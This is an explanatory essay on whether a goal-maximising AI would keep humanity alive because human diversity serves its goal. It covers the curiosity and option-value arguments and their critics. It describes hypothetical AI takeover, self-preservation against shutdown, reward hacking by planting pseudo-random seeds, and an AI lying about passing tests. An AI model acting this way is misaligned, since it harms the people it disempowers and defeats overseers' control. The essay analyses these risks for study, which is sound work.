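# Would an AI keep a diversity of agents and values because diversity serves its own goal?

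## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worry about a system that becomes far more capable than people and pursues a goal in which people play no part. Some writers see a reason for hope even then. They argue that a world with many different people produces more discoveries, methods and points of view than a uniform one. They conclude that an AI whose goal was to increase knowledge, intelligence or output would keep people around because they helped it reach that goal, whether or not it cared about them.

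Suppose an AI's only aim is to maximize the total knowledge in the world, and it controls the planet's land, power stations and factories, with nobody able to stop it. The eight billion or so people living on that land know a good deal and sometimes discover more. They also use food and energy, and occupy land where the AI could build laboratories and data centres. The AI might leave them all in place, keep only a few, or record what they know and clear the land. It will choose the option it expects to result in the most knowledge.

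An agent like this is an *optimiser*, meaning that it chooses whatever it expects will score highest on some measure. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), uses the standard formal version, in which a utility function gives every possible outcome a number and the agent follows the strategy with the highest expected number. The definition allows any ranking of outcomes, so an optimiser can want anything. Real AI systems may not work this way. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that language models pick plausible next steps under the influence of many learned values, and that a strict maximiser would face more possibilities than any computer could compare. If he is right about every powerful AI, none of them will be optimisers and the argument about variety won't apply to them.

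An *aggregate measure* is one number for a whole population or world, such as total welfare or total output. Total knowledge can be an aggregate measure only once somebody has decided how to count it. Computer scientists have done this for a single learner. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, includes "knowledge-seeking agents", a design that dates back to Laurent Orseau's work in 2011. One version scores itself by information gain, which is the fall in its uncertainty after an observation. If it thinks four hypotheses are equally likely, it has 2 bits of uncertainty; an observation that rules out two of them leaves 1 bit, for a gain of 1 bit. Another version seeks out whatever it cannot predict. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that random noise distracts this second version from working out what its world is like, so it might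 watch static on a screen for ever. Both are reasonable ways to count knowledge, but they lead to different behaviour, and both count only what one agent learns. To count knowledge for the whole world, somebody would also have to decide whether knowledge in human heads counts, and whether a fact that a million people know counts once or a million times.

Something has *final value* for an agent if the agent wants it for its own sake, and *instrumental value* if the agent wants it only as a means to something else. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) calls something with instrumental value a "stepping stone". For the AI in the example, knowledge has final value, while a telescope and a human astronomer have only instrumental value. The AI would replace either of them if something better became available.

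*Variety*, or diversity, is difference among the members of a population. Variety of agents means many separate decision-makers who differ in skill, experience or situation. Variety of ideas means different hypotheses and methods. The number of agents does not determine the number of ideas, since one researcher may consider ten rival theories and a million copies of one program may share a single theory. Variety of values means that agents want different things. An optimiser has the least obvious reason to welcome variety of values, because agents with other aims will spend resources on those aims. Even if many hypotheses are useful, it does not follow that many agents are, still less agents who want something other than what the AI wants.

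### Two theses about the goals of a powerful AI

High intelligence alone may not lead an AI to value a varied, populated world. The usual argument for this is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named and defended in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and discussed again in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve any goal, even counting the grains of sand on a beach. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple mind may have no room for complicated goals, and a mind that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build, but it does mean we can't infer that an AI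 will be curious, kind and fond of culture just because it is highly intelligent. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) concludes that designers who want a system to have good goals must put them there. Heylighen denies that the thesis applies to language models, which pick up values and knowledge together from the same human texts. *What might superintelligences value?*, a short essay on Oxford University Press's blog, contrasts David Hume's view that reason serves desire with a Kantian view that rational beings come to want the same things as they learn more. It warns that even if superintelligent minds did converge on the same values, those values might have no place for humans.

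Final goals may vary without limit, but the means to them seem to overlap a great deal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) described several "drives" that he expected in advanced AI of any design unless its makers took steps against them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot that wants only to play chess. It resists being switched off because it could then play no chess, and it tries to get more computers because they would improve its play. Bostrom generalised the point as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some things raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own mind, developing better technology, and acquiring more resources.

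Those who argue that an AI would keep a varied humanity are in effect proposing to add variety to the five, and some of them say so explicitly. *Instrumental convergence and human extinction*, a forum post, considers a hypothetical AI whose final goal is to learn and grow, and infers that it would treat the survival and well-being of humans as useful for that goal. Elon Musk similarly claims that a curious AI would find humanity too interesting to destroy.

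The proposal has some support in existing theory. Bostrom expects agents to want many kinds of information as part of improving their minds, and Tarsney's list of means that others have proposed includes both information and keeping one's options open. People who differ from one another are a source of information. On the standard model that Bostrom cites, the value of information depends on how much better the agent would choose with it than without it. Suppose one research method yields 60 units of knowledge for certain, and another yields either 100 or nothing, with equal odds. An AI that knows only this takes the 60, because the gamble averages 50. If somebody could tell it in advance how the gamble would turn out, it would gamble when the result would be 100 and take the 60 otherwise, for an average of 80. That information is worth 20 units. If the safe method yielded 100 instead, the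 same information would be worth nothing, because it could not change the choice. Likewise, what a varied humanity knows or might discover has instrumental value to the optimiser only so far as it would change what the optimiser does.

Agents also do not always pursue what would be useful to them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that Bostrom moves from the claim that certain means would help with many goals to the claim that many agents would pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other things. Even if agents pursue something, they may not go to great lengths for it. Thorstad uses these distinctions to doubt that AI systems would seize power, but they are equally a reason to doubt that an AI's interest in variety would protect us. The claim that an AI would seek variety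 is stronger than the claim that variety helps with many goals, and the claim that it would seek enough variety to leave humanity alive and well is much stronger still. Tarsney, who is friendlier to instrumental convergence, proves that no convergent means, whether power or anything else, ranks all the options an agent might face. So even if variety were a convergent means, in many situations that alone would not tell us what the AI would do.

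An AI with a use for human variety would usually also have a use for the matter and energy that humans take up, and a reason to remove anything that could threaten it. Bostrom notes in a footnote that people may be threats and "certainly constitute physical resources."

### Three claims about variety

Much of the appeal of the argument comes from running together three different claims about why variety matters.

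One reason to keep variety is that it is good in itself. Someone who believes this regards the death of a language or the extinction of a species as a loss even if nobody would ever have had a use for it. The belief may well be true. But according to the orthogonality thesis, an AI could fully understand the argument for it and still not be motivated by it, unless its designers had made variety one of its final values.

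Another is that variety is useful to us. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* asks how well the future would go if many people with different values held power, rather than a few. In one of its toy models, some powerholders want to fill the universe with diverse flourishing beings, while others want the same resources for something incompatible. Without such a conflict, a single powerholder with the right values may do a great deal of good, and a larger, more mixed group is more likely to include one. The paper also suggests that people who argue with each other about their values may end up with better ones. These are reasons for humans to share power widely, but an AI that already has a final goal and wants to keep it may not have any of them.

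The claim at issue is that variety is useful to the AI for achieving its own goal. This is a prediction about what an optimiser would do, and evidence for either of the other claims does not support it. A reader can value human diversity highly and still conclude that a knowledge-maximiser would not keep it.

### Five conditions

For the usefulness of variety to protect humans, five things must all be true:

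1. The measure rises with variety.
2. Human variety adds something that the AI cannot get more cheaply elsewhere.
3. It takes living people; records or simulations of them will not do.
4. It takes many people, free and in good health.
5. The gain exceeds the cost and risk of keeping them, for as long as the AI holds power.

The knowledge-maximiser shows why each condition is needed, because what happens to people depends on which one fails. If its measure of knowledge does not rise with variety, variety gives it no reason to keep anyone. If the measure does rise with variety but the AI has a source that takes fewer resources than people, it will use that source instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise this objection in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, where they argue that purpose-built AI minds could be more diverse than people and use less energy. If human variety is irreplaceable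 but a good enough record captures it, the AI scans every brain and library and then reuses the land. If the AI needs living people but a few thousand are enough, it might keep only that many, perhaps in enclosures and sedated between experiments. Humanity would then survive, but hardly in the way that people hoping for protection have in mind.

The last condition is that eight billion people must add more knowledge than the AI could get from the best alternative use of the land and energy they consume. The difference must be large enough to outweigh the risk that they switch the AI off or build a rival. This must also remain true over time. Bostrom imagines an AI that treats humans well because this happens to be the best way to calculate more digits of pi. Once it expects more digits from destroying them, he writes, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn." Extinction is permanent,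 unlike the loss of a telescope, which the AI could rebuild if it changed its mind. If the balance had a 1% chance of tipping against people in any given year, the chance that it never tipped in a century would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%.

The five conditions are less likely to all be true than any one of them is alone. Suppose each has a 70% chance of being true and they are independent, meaning that whether one is true doesn't affect the odds of the others. The chance that all five are true is then 0.7⁵, or about 17%. These numbers are an illustration rather than an estimate, because nobody has measured any of the five.

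The five conditions are probably not independent. If human minds are very hard to imitate, the AI is more likely to lack an easier source of what they offer, and simulations are more likely to fail. If each condition has a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from zero, if at least one always fails, to 70%, if they all hold or fail together. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith faced the same problem in a six-step argument that AI will disempower humanity, and Thorstad notes that Carlsmith dealt with it by making each step conditional on those before it. The probabilities can then be multiplied without assuming independence. If the first condition has a 70% chance of holding, and each later one has a 70% chance given that the earlier ones hold, the result is again 17%. Whatever the true figure is, it would be the chance that people's usefulness protects them, not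 their overall chance of survival. An AI might also spare them because its designers had succeeded in making it care about them, or because it never became strong enough to have the choice.

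## The view that a curious AI would keep humans

The best-known version of the argument comes from Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how people should relate to a far larger population of AIs. Musk doubted that people would be in charge, but he thought they could give AI the right values, and he pointed to xAI's mission, which is to understand the universe. He argued that an AI with that goal would have to be curious and would have to exist, so it would want intelligence to survive and spread. It would want more intelligence ("scale") and more kinds of it ("scope"), including the human kind. Humans are also part of the universe, so such an AI would want to see what became of them.

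Patel objected that people also try to understand the universe, but they have not tried to spread chimpanzees. Musk answered that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but had made protected zones for them. Patel asked if that was the best humans could expect. Musk thought that Grok, xAI's model, would care about expanding human civilisation. He compared a good outcome to Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which hugely intelligent machines run a society where people live in comfort.

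Patel then asked, "Are humans really the most interesting collection of atoms?" Musk said that humans are more interesting than rocks, and Earth more interesting than Mars. Patel replied that humans are less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into, and asked why it would not prefer robots. Musk answered, "You need not just scale, but also scope." He argued that getting rid of humanity would yield only a few more robots, all identical to those the AI already had. The AI would also "lose the information associated with humanity", including any chance to see how people might evolve.

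The reasoning about robots is better than it may sound, because it concerns how little the AI would gain by adding to the machine intelligence it already has. Musk imagines a future with a million times as much machine intelligence as human. If the AI then replaced every human mind with ten times as much intelligence of its own, the total would grow by about one part in a hundred thousand. The AI would lose a whole kind of mind, and perhaps the only civilisation it had ever been able to watch. An AI that cared even slightly about scope might well refuse that trade.

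But as Patel pointed out, the AI could build a million varieties of robot. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) made the same point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, asking "why not make the AIs be different from each other?" if difference is what the AI cares about. He added that Musk compares humanity with trivial alternatives, whereas a maximiser would look for the best one. Patel allowed that humans and varied robots could coexist, with humans on Earth and the robots in other star systems. Still, each new kind of robot makes humans a smaller part of the total variety, so losing them would matter less to the AI.

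Musk argues that people would be useful to a curious AI in two ways. They could help it understand the universe, and it could study them as part of the universe. He expects human intelligence to fall below 1% of the total, so their help may not count for much. People could still be worth keeping as subjects of study even if they contributed no ideas, but that wouldn't guarantee them freedom or comfort, because a researcher can learn a lot from subjects who have neither.

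When Patel took Musk to be hinting that humans would stay in control, Musk said that they would not control something vastly more intelligent than themselves. Patel suggested that this made him a "doomer" whose best hope was that the AI would find people interesting, and Musk replied that he was "just trying to be realistic". People would therefore be unable to enforce better terms, or to hold the AI to the arrangement if it later changed its mind about what was interesting.

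Musk has held this view since at least April 2023, when he told Fox News that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to annihilate people, because they are "an interesting part of the universe" (Inquirer's *Elon Musk says he will start ‘TruthGPT’ AI*, 2023). That July, in a public discussion of xAI, he called a maximally curious AI the best idea he had for AI safety. He preferred it to programming morality into an AI, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), recorded some months after the conversation with Patel, he still thinks that a truth-seeking and curious AI "will foster humanity". When the interviewer reminded him of his old prediction that people would at best be the AI's pet Labradors, he replied that Labradors are "pretty happy creatures". He does not claim certainty: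 he told Patel that he was only describing probabilities, and he told The Economist that some risk remains.

### Arguments for AIs that are not curious

Musk's argument applies only to an AI that wants understanding for its own sake. Other writers think almost any powerful AI would preserve humanity to learn from it.

On this view, even an AI that wants only to make paperclips, the standard example of a pointless goal, will make more of them if it has an accurate model of the world, and it improves that model by finding patterns in data. Data from its own simulations adds nothing, because a simulation only works out the consequences of what the AI already knows. New patterns have to come from the outside world, which is mostly empty space, gas and rock. Life on Earth and human civilisation are the richest known source of unfamiliar patterns, and the AI cannot tell in advance which of them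 will matter. Something it learned from human affairs might one day decide a contest with a rival from another part of the galaxy that has a different goal. If the AI destroyed humanity, it would destroy training data that it had not finished using. If it interfered, it would spoil the data, much as text written by one language model contaminates the training set of the next. So once it had made itself safe, it would build most of its industry in space and leave people alone, perhaps without their ever finding out.

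The claim about simulations is too strong. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber recalls a neural network that IBM built in the 1990s, which learned backgammon by playing against itself. The rules of backgammon contain no strategic advice in a form that a player can use, so the network still had a great deal to learn by working out their consequences. But a simulation cannot reveal a fact about the world that its builder left out, so the argument still holds for such facts.

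Leaving people undisturbed would also limit what an AI could learn about them. It would have to wait for useful cases to occur, and often could not tell a cause from a coincidence. It could instead keep one population untouched as a baseline and experiment on the others, or do without people and build some other system, living or mechanical, to produce new patterns. A curious AI would have reason to interfere little with all of humanity only if that served its curiosity better than these alternatives. Defenders of the argument accept that the AI would put its own survival first, so it would leave people alone only if they posed no threat.

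An older and more specific argument is that an AI would study us to prepare for meeting aliens. An AI that spreads through space may eventually meet them, or machines they built, and a mistake about them could be fatal. It knows of only one planet that produced intelligent life and then AI. So even an AI that wanted only gold atoms would preserve the history of its origins, and run simulations of that history, to work out what it might encounter and how to respond. Supporters do not claim that this holds for every possible AI, or even for 99% of those that people are likely to build.

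Curiosity gives an AI a good reason to keep records of humanity, but a weaker one to keep people alive. One generation might supply all the data it needs. Simulated people might do as well as living ones, and a faithful simulation of history would include the famines and wars. Human history is also only one case, however closely the AI studies it. The AI might learn more about the range of possible aliens by designing new organisms or watching how different AIs develop. Supporters reply that humanity holds so much evidence that the AI could study it for billions of years without exhausting it. Even then, the AI might have a better use for the resources needed to keep people alive.

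### A formula for curiosity

None of these writers defines "interesting". Schmidhuber does, precisely enough to calculate with. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes a learner that stores everything it observes and keeps trying to describe the whole record in fewer bits. Any regularity helps. Newton's law of gravity takes only a few symbols to write down, and somebody who knows it can describe the fall of a thousand apples far more briefly than somebody who has to list every position. The learner earns a reward whenever its description gets shorter:

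reward = C(old model, record) − C(new model, record)

C is the length in bits of the record after the learner has compressed it with that model. Both terms use the same record, so the learner gets no reward merely for collecting more data.

Suppose a learner has a record of 1,000 bits. It notices a pattern that lets it describe the record in 700 bits, and gets a reward of 300. A refinement that shortens the description to 690 bits adds a reward of only 10. If the record is pure noise, no model shortens it, and the learner gets no reward however long it tries. A learner in total darkness gets no reward either, because it can soon predict everything it will see. The learner is rewarded only for data that it can't yet compress but can learn to compress. Schmidhuber compares this to choosing a song. You pick something unfamiliar in which you can soon begin to hear a pattern, rather than a song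 you have just heard ten times in a row or one so strange that you can hear no order in it.

Schmidhuber's 1990 design rewarded the learner for its prediction errors, on the optimistic assumption that a learner with large errors would then reduce them. Such a learner could end up watching static forever, as some knowledge-seeking agents do. In 1991 he began to reward improvements in prediction instead.

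On this theory, how interesting something is depends on the observer. Schmidhuber suggests that people with some training in Schönberg's twelve-tone music enjoy it more than others because they can find the order in it. By the same reasoning, an AI new to Earth might find people more interesting than rocks, as Musk claims, but might not after watching them for a century. The theory does support Musk in that an ideal learner of this kind would not destroy a rich source of future discoveries for a small gain today, because it chooses its actions to maximize the total reward it expects over the rest of its life.

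The theory gives the learner little reason to keep a large number of people. In Schmidhuber's example, a learner stores faces by remembering one typical face and recording how each of the others deviates from it. Suppose a thousand faces take 1,000 bits each, or a million bits in all. With a typical face of 1,000 bits and 200 bits for each deviation, the total falls to 201,000 bits, and the learner's reward is the 799,000 bits saved. It can store the next thousand faces at 200 bits each straight away, so it gets no further reward unless it finds a new pattern in the deviations. People who differ in patterned ways are therefore worth studying until the learner has found the patterns, and if people differ only at random, keeping eight billion of them is about as useful to the learner as keeping a few.

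### Objections to the curious AI

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Musk's July 2023 statement the same month in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He grants that an AI might be curious about people but doubts that people would benefit. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he writes, but "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies." A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness. It might make half of humanity flourish and half suffer, as a control group, or keep people in tanks and prod them to see what happened.

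Schmidhuber's formula does nothing to prevent this, because it rewards the learner for seeking out experiments and contains no term for anyone's welfare. Some experiments would need healthy people living freely, but others would need people under extreme stress. For example, a learner studying how people respond to hunger would learn more by starving some of them than by feeding them all.

Alexander also expects the AI to lose interest. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see how they would behave, but went back to crueller experiments once they had found out. The formula strengthens this objection, because the rewards from a fixed record can't total more than the difference between its original length and its shortest possible description. If the shortest description of the 1,000-bit record is 650 bits, the learner can earn at most 350 bits, and its first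 two improvements earned 310. A more capable AI would earn the remaining 40 sooner. Schmidhuber expects AIs to be "super interested in us" only as long as they do not understand life and civilisation. He told The Hindu that in the long run they will be much more interested in other AIs. He makes the same prediction in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, where he compares AIs to people, who lose interest in things once they understand them.

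Alexander also objects that leaving society intact may be an inefficient way to study it. The AI might dissect a few thousand people, work out the basic principles, and simulate the rest, perhaps as crudely as the citizens in a computer game if that took fewer resources. Under the formula, a perfect compressor that knew the program behind a simulation would already have a short description of everything that happened in it, so it would earn no reward by watching. Real learners are limited, so they could still earn rewards by finding patterns they had not foreseen. The formula also lets a learner earn rewards from old data. Schmidhuber wants the learner to keep its entire history, so an AI with good records of humanity could go on finding patterns in them after the people were gone.

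Alexander also worries that a curious AI might value complexity for its own sake. Random noise is more complex than people by some technical definitions, so the AI might replace people with noise. This would be a real danger with the 1990 design, but the later formula gives pure noise no value.

However, an AI could earn a lot of reward by disguising order as noise and then revealing the order to itself. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this trick in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Yudkowsky put it to Schmidhuber at a conference in 2009. The trick uses a pseudo-random number generator, a short program that turns a small number, called a seed, into a long string of digits with no visible pattern. Suppose the AI builds a device that secretly picks a 100-bit seed and prints a million bits, which the AI records but cannot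 compress. When the device then reveals the seed, the AI can replace the million bits with the seed and the short program, earning nearly a million bits of reward. It can repeat this indefinitely with new seeds, on as many devices as it can build.

Schmidhuber also gives a version of his measure that penalizes computing time, but the penalty grows by only one bit each time the running time doubles. A program that ran for a million steps would lose about 20 bits of its reward. A designer could refuse to reward the AI for patterns it had planted itself, but would then need a test to identify those patterns, and an AI that governed human society would have planted many of the patterns in that society.

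Alexander's remaining objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI this goal, or any other. Developers reward a system for certain behaviour, but many different goals could produce that behaviour. An AI that finds lost Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons looks curious, but its goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system. The surest way to achieve that might be to remove all the atoms, so that there are none it could be wrong about. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Musk's hope that the AI will ask where humanity is going. The AI could answer that question most easily by stopping humanity from going anywhere.

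The formula rules out these particular goals because it rewards progress, not certainty alone, and an AI that had emptied the solar system would have nothing left there to learn. But this applies only to an AI that actually pursues the formula, and writing a goal down does not show that training has produced it. Musk told Patel that developers could train an AI by testing its designs against the laws of physics, which nobody can get around. Patel replied that an AI could pass such tests and still lie to people about what it had done. A mistake might also be hard to undo. Alexander would prefer an AI that follows orders, because its owner could tell it to be curious and later tell it to stop.

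### Whether a changing society stays interesting

Defenders can answer the charge of boredom by pointing out that people keep inventing music, machines, religions and forms of government, some of which have patterns that nobody had seen before. Schmidhuber thinks that compression progress drives scientists and artists too, and that artists try to create data with regularities that nobody yet knows. If he is right, many people spend their lives producing what a curious AI would want.

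Suppose people add 1,000 bits to the record every year, and the AI can find enough new patterns to shorten the record by 50 bits. Its reward is then 50 bits a year for as long as people keep changing. Because the AI plans ahead, it counts these future rewards when it decides whether to keep people around. An archive could not replace them, because it gains no new data after it is closed. This is the best reading of Musk's remark that the AI would want to see how humanity might evolve. An AI need not lose interest in a society merely because it understands the society's past.

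An AI's curiosity would protect people only if they produced patterns that were new to the AI, not just to themselves. An AI with a good model of how people invent things might foresee most of their inventions, or have thought of them already. Each election or love affair is a new event, but if it follows a familiar pattern, the AI can compress it at once and gets no reward. The details that don't fit a familiar pattern may be mostly noise, which gives the AI nothing to learn.

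The 50 bits a year would also have to compare well with other uses of the AI's time and resources. Schmidhuber's learner drops a subject when it could make progress elsewhere with less effort, and in *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to find far more "interesting" uses for our matter and energy. The AI also wouldn't have to accept the rate of change people chose. It could isolate populations from one another so that they developed new languages, or provoke revolutions to see what governments resulted. Faster change might make people more rewarding to study, but it might also make their lives worse.

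Schmidhuber does not rely on curiosity to protect people forever. He told The Hindu that AIs will move out into space, where there is a billion times more sunlight than on Earth, and will have very little to do with humans. He does not expect them to exterminate humans, and compares this to people having no wish to exterminate frogs. But he admits that people have wiped out many species by accident, including some they never knew existed. Curiosity would give an AI that had stopped learning from people no reason to avoid accidentally wiping them out too.

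## The view that humans should be kept for uses not yet known

An AI that had nothing left to learn from people might still keep them in case it needed them later. Some writers have addressed this argument directly to a future AI. Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2017) tries to convince an AI indifferent to people that sparing them would help it reach its goal, whatever that is. Turchin expects such an AI to read much of what people have written about AI. An open letter from 2023 made a similar, shorter case, which Kanad Chakrabarti (2025) later revised.

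Their main argument is that an AI may learn only later that people are useful. An AI that goes on to turn planets into computers will know far more by then than when it first gained power, but if it has already killed everyone, it may be unable to get them back. Turchin (2021), in a revised *Message to Any Future AI*, points out that an AI that spares people now can still choose later whether to kill them, a choice it loses by killing them now. The writers also warn the AI that it may be inside a simulated test, that aliens may judge it by how it treated people, and that its makers may have hidden a trap in its code, but those warnings would apply even if people were useless.

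Turchin suggests that the AI might sell people to another AI that valued them, put them to work, or run computations on their brains. Chakrabarti suggests that it might want "a diversity of cognitive approaches", in case the human way of handling information complements its own. He also thinks that a few people among the billions produce ideas unlike anything that came before, and that the rest sustain the civilisation those few depend on. The argument doesn't require any of these uses to be likely, only that the AI cannot yet rule them all out.

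### How waiting can be worth something

Economists worked out the logic in the 1970s while studying the irreversible development of wild land (Arrow and Fisher, 1974, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*; Henry, 1974, *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*). Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, restate the result that a planner who ignores the chance of learning more later will always undervalue preservation. This planner leaves out *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open while one may still learn something that bears on it. Economists often call this version quasi-option value.

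The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that a country could clear for farmland. Clearing it now would yield 10 units from the first harvests and 100 from later ones, or 110 in all. The forest yields nothing at present, but it has a 40% chance of turning out to contain something worth 200. If the country had to make a permanent choice now, it would clear the forest, because preserving it is worth only 80 on average.

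Now suppose the country will find out what the forest contains after the first harvests. If it waits, there is a 40% chance that it keeps the forest and gets 200, and a 60% chance that it clears the forest late and gets 100. The average is 80 + 60 = 140. The OECD measures option value as the amount by which the average from waiting exceeds the average from the better of the two immediate commitments, which here is 140 − 110 = 30. The country doesn't need to be cautious to prefer waiting, since it is only comparing averages.

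Waiting is better only if the country is uncertain about what the forest contains, expects to learn more, and cannot undo the loss. If it already knew what the forest contained, it would have no reason to wait. If it would learn nothing more, it would end up clearing the forest anyway and would have lost the first 10 units. And if it could fully restore the forest for 20 units, it would do best to clear it at once. It would gain the first 10 units, then replant if the forest proved valuable (200 − 20 = 180) or keep farming if it did not (100). The average is 10 + 72 + 60 = 142, slightly more than the 140 from waiting. With these numbers, waiting is better only if replanting costs more than 25 units.

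Most real losses are partly reversible. Fisher and Hanemann describe polluted lakes where the trout may never return, even after the water clears, because another species has taken their place. A humanity that the AI had destroyed and rebuilt might likewise differ from the original. The 2023 letter warns in particular that the rebuilt people would be much less inclined to trust the AI.

Option value can also be real but small. The OECD cites a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how much the forests were worth to the rest of the world.

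### What the AI would pay to keep people

Suppose human variety has a 1% chance of proving worth 1,000 units to the AI, and that keeping people until the AI finds out uses up 2 units. The expected gain from keeping them is 10 units, so the AI keeps them.

Now suppose the AI has records good enough to rebuild humanity using 50 units. If it destroys people and later needs them, it loses at most the 50 units it would use to rebuild them. The chance that it will need them is only 1%, so keeping people is worth 0.5 units on average. Upkeep takes 2 units, so the AI keeps the records and destroys the people.

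In general, the AI keeps people only if

p × (V or R, whichever is smaller) > c

where p is the chance that they prove useful, V is what they would then be worth, R is the cost of rebuilding them, and c is the cost of keeping them until the AI knows. If p is 1% and c is 2, both V and R must be more than 200. Defenders of the argument tend to stress how valuable humanity might turn out to be. But if the AI could rebuild humanity for 50, it would make no difference whether people might prove worth a thousand units or a billion.

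The letters give little support for a high R. The 2023 letter suggests that bringing people back would probably take a lot of resources, and asks the AI whether it is sure that keeping them would take more. Turchin even tells the AI how to keep R low. If it must kill people, he asks it to freeze their brains or at least scan them, so that it can reconstruct them later, when matter and computation may be more plentiful.

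If upkeep takes 2 units per century and the AI needs ten centuries to find out whether people are useful to it, the total is 20, which is more than the expected gain. If the AI finds out quickly, upkeep takes little, but the protection is short, because in the example there is a 99% chance that the AI learns people are of no use to it and then has no further reason to keep them. So option value can give an AI a good reason to postpone killing people even if it will probably kill them in the end. Chakrabarti asks for little more than such a deferral, "perhaps for hundreds of years". That would be worth a great deal to everyone alive today, though much less to anyone who hopes that humanity has a long future.

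Turchin relies mainly on c being tiny. He estimates that an AI could house people in space with about 10 tons of material each, or around 100 billion tons for all of humanity. The Earth weighs about 60 billion times as much, and he thinks it makes up only half of the easily reached solid matter in the inner solar system, so housing everyone would take less than one part in 100 billion of that matter. Chakrabarti makes a similar point about energy, since life on Earth uses only a small part of the sunlight it receives.

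However, Turchin's figure is for a place on a space station, and he admits that preserving the whole Earth would take the most resources of any option for an AI early in its development. He also estimates that a small group of people would need a station of several thousand tons or less, and that the information about humanity would fit in a few milligrams of advanced computing material. An AI that wanted only to keep its options open would have little reason to use 100 billion tons of material if a few milligrams were enough.

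He is much less careful in estimating the benefit. He thinks it "safe to say" that people are worth 1% of all the resources available to the AI, but he doesn't calculate this. Nearly everything might have some undiscovered use, including every mountain and every species of beetle, and an AI that preserved it all could build almost nothing. Defenders of the view therefore need to show that people are more likely to prove useful than most other things. Conservationists who make this argument for wild species can at least point to drugs that came from such species.

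Sparing people could also lead to losses that the AI could not undo. The OECD notes a similar problem with climate policy, where waiting avoids unrecoverable spending but allows warming that can't be reversed. If people switched the AI off, it would lose all its options. Suppose it expects to achieve a million units over its whole future. Then even a 1 in 100,000 chance that people stop it reduces that by 10 units on average, which cancels the gain in the example.

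Turchin replies that killing people would rarely make an AI safer. While it is weak enough for people to switch off, it also needs them to run the power stations. Once it can manage without them, it can probably protect itself from any human weapon. This is a good answer to the threat of being switched off, but a weaker one to the threat that people might build a rival AI. Waiting also has drawbacks even if the AI has no enemies. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay often reduces the benefits of acting and sometimes means losing the chance to act. Turchin accepts that an AI in a hurry to colonise the galaxy might take the Earth apart for materials.

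### Replies to the letters

One reader of the 2023 letter answered it in the role of an AI that wants only to make as many copies as possible of some pointless shape. Such an AI, the reader wrote, would probably keep people in some form for now, because that would take few resources and they might turn out to help. But its first priority would be to work out the best strategy, so its uncertainty would not protect people for long. Once it knew that strategy, it would keep them only if doing so was the best way to make the shapes. An optimiser in the worked example's position would reason the same way.

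Another critic wrote a counter-letter giving the AI reasons not to preserve humanity, or at least not most of it. The critic objects that the 2023 letter has no figures showing that rebuilding people would take more resources than keeping them. Even if a use for people might turn up, the critic argues, a few thousand would be enough, just as nobody needs a billion three-toed sloths to conserve the species. The AI could house them in a space habitat and turn off the life support if they rebelled. The critic hopes that an AI would be merciful, but thinks that billions of free people would never accept its rule and would eventually build AIs to challenge it.

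A few thousand people would preserve the traits most people share but might lack rare ones. If the AI eventually needed a trait that one person in a million has, a random sample of 8,000 people would have only about a 0.8% chance of including it. The AI does not know in advance which differences will matter, so the argument from unknown uses is strongest when it is about variety. Still, the AI could choose 8,000 people who differed as much as possible and store everyone else's genome. To justify keeping billions of people alive, it would have to expect to need something that only a large, living civilisation could produce, as Chakrabarti believes.

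Other readers worried that, if the argument worked, an AI that kept people only for their possible uses might not give them lives worth living. The letters could then save humanity from extinction but lead to something worse. Turchin's list of uses includes factory work, sorting garbage and serving as components of a computer, and an AI could want people for any of these without caring how they felt. Turchin replies that an AI with an arbitrary goal would have little reason to torture people, and that torture would ruin their value in trade with anyone who cared about them. He is probably right about deliberate torture, but an AI could also neglect people because looking after them would take more resources.

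Turchin also calls unbearable suffering irreversible, because nobody can change the past. Option value would then give the AI a reason to hesitate before causing it, but only if the AI thought the suffering might one day matter to its own goal.

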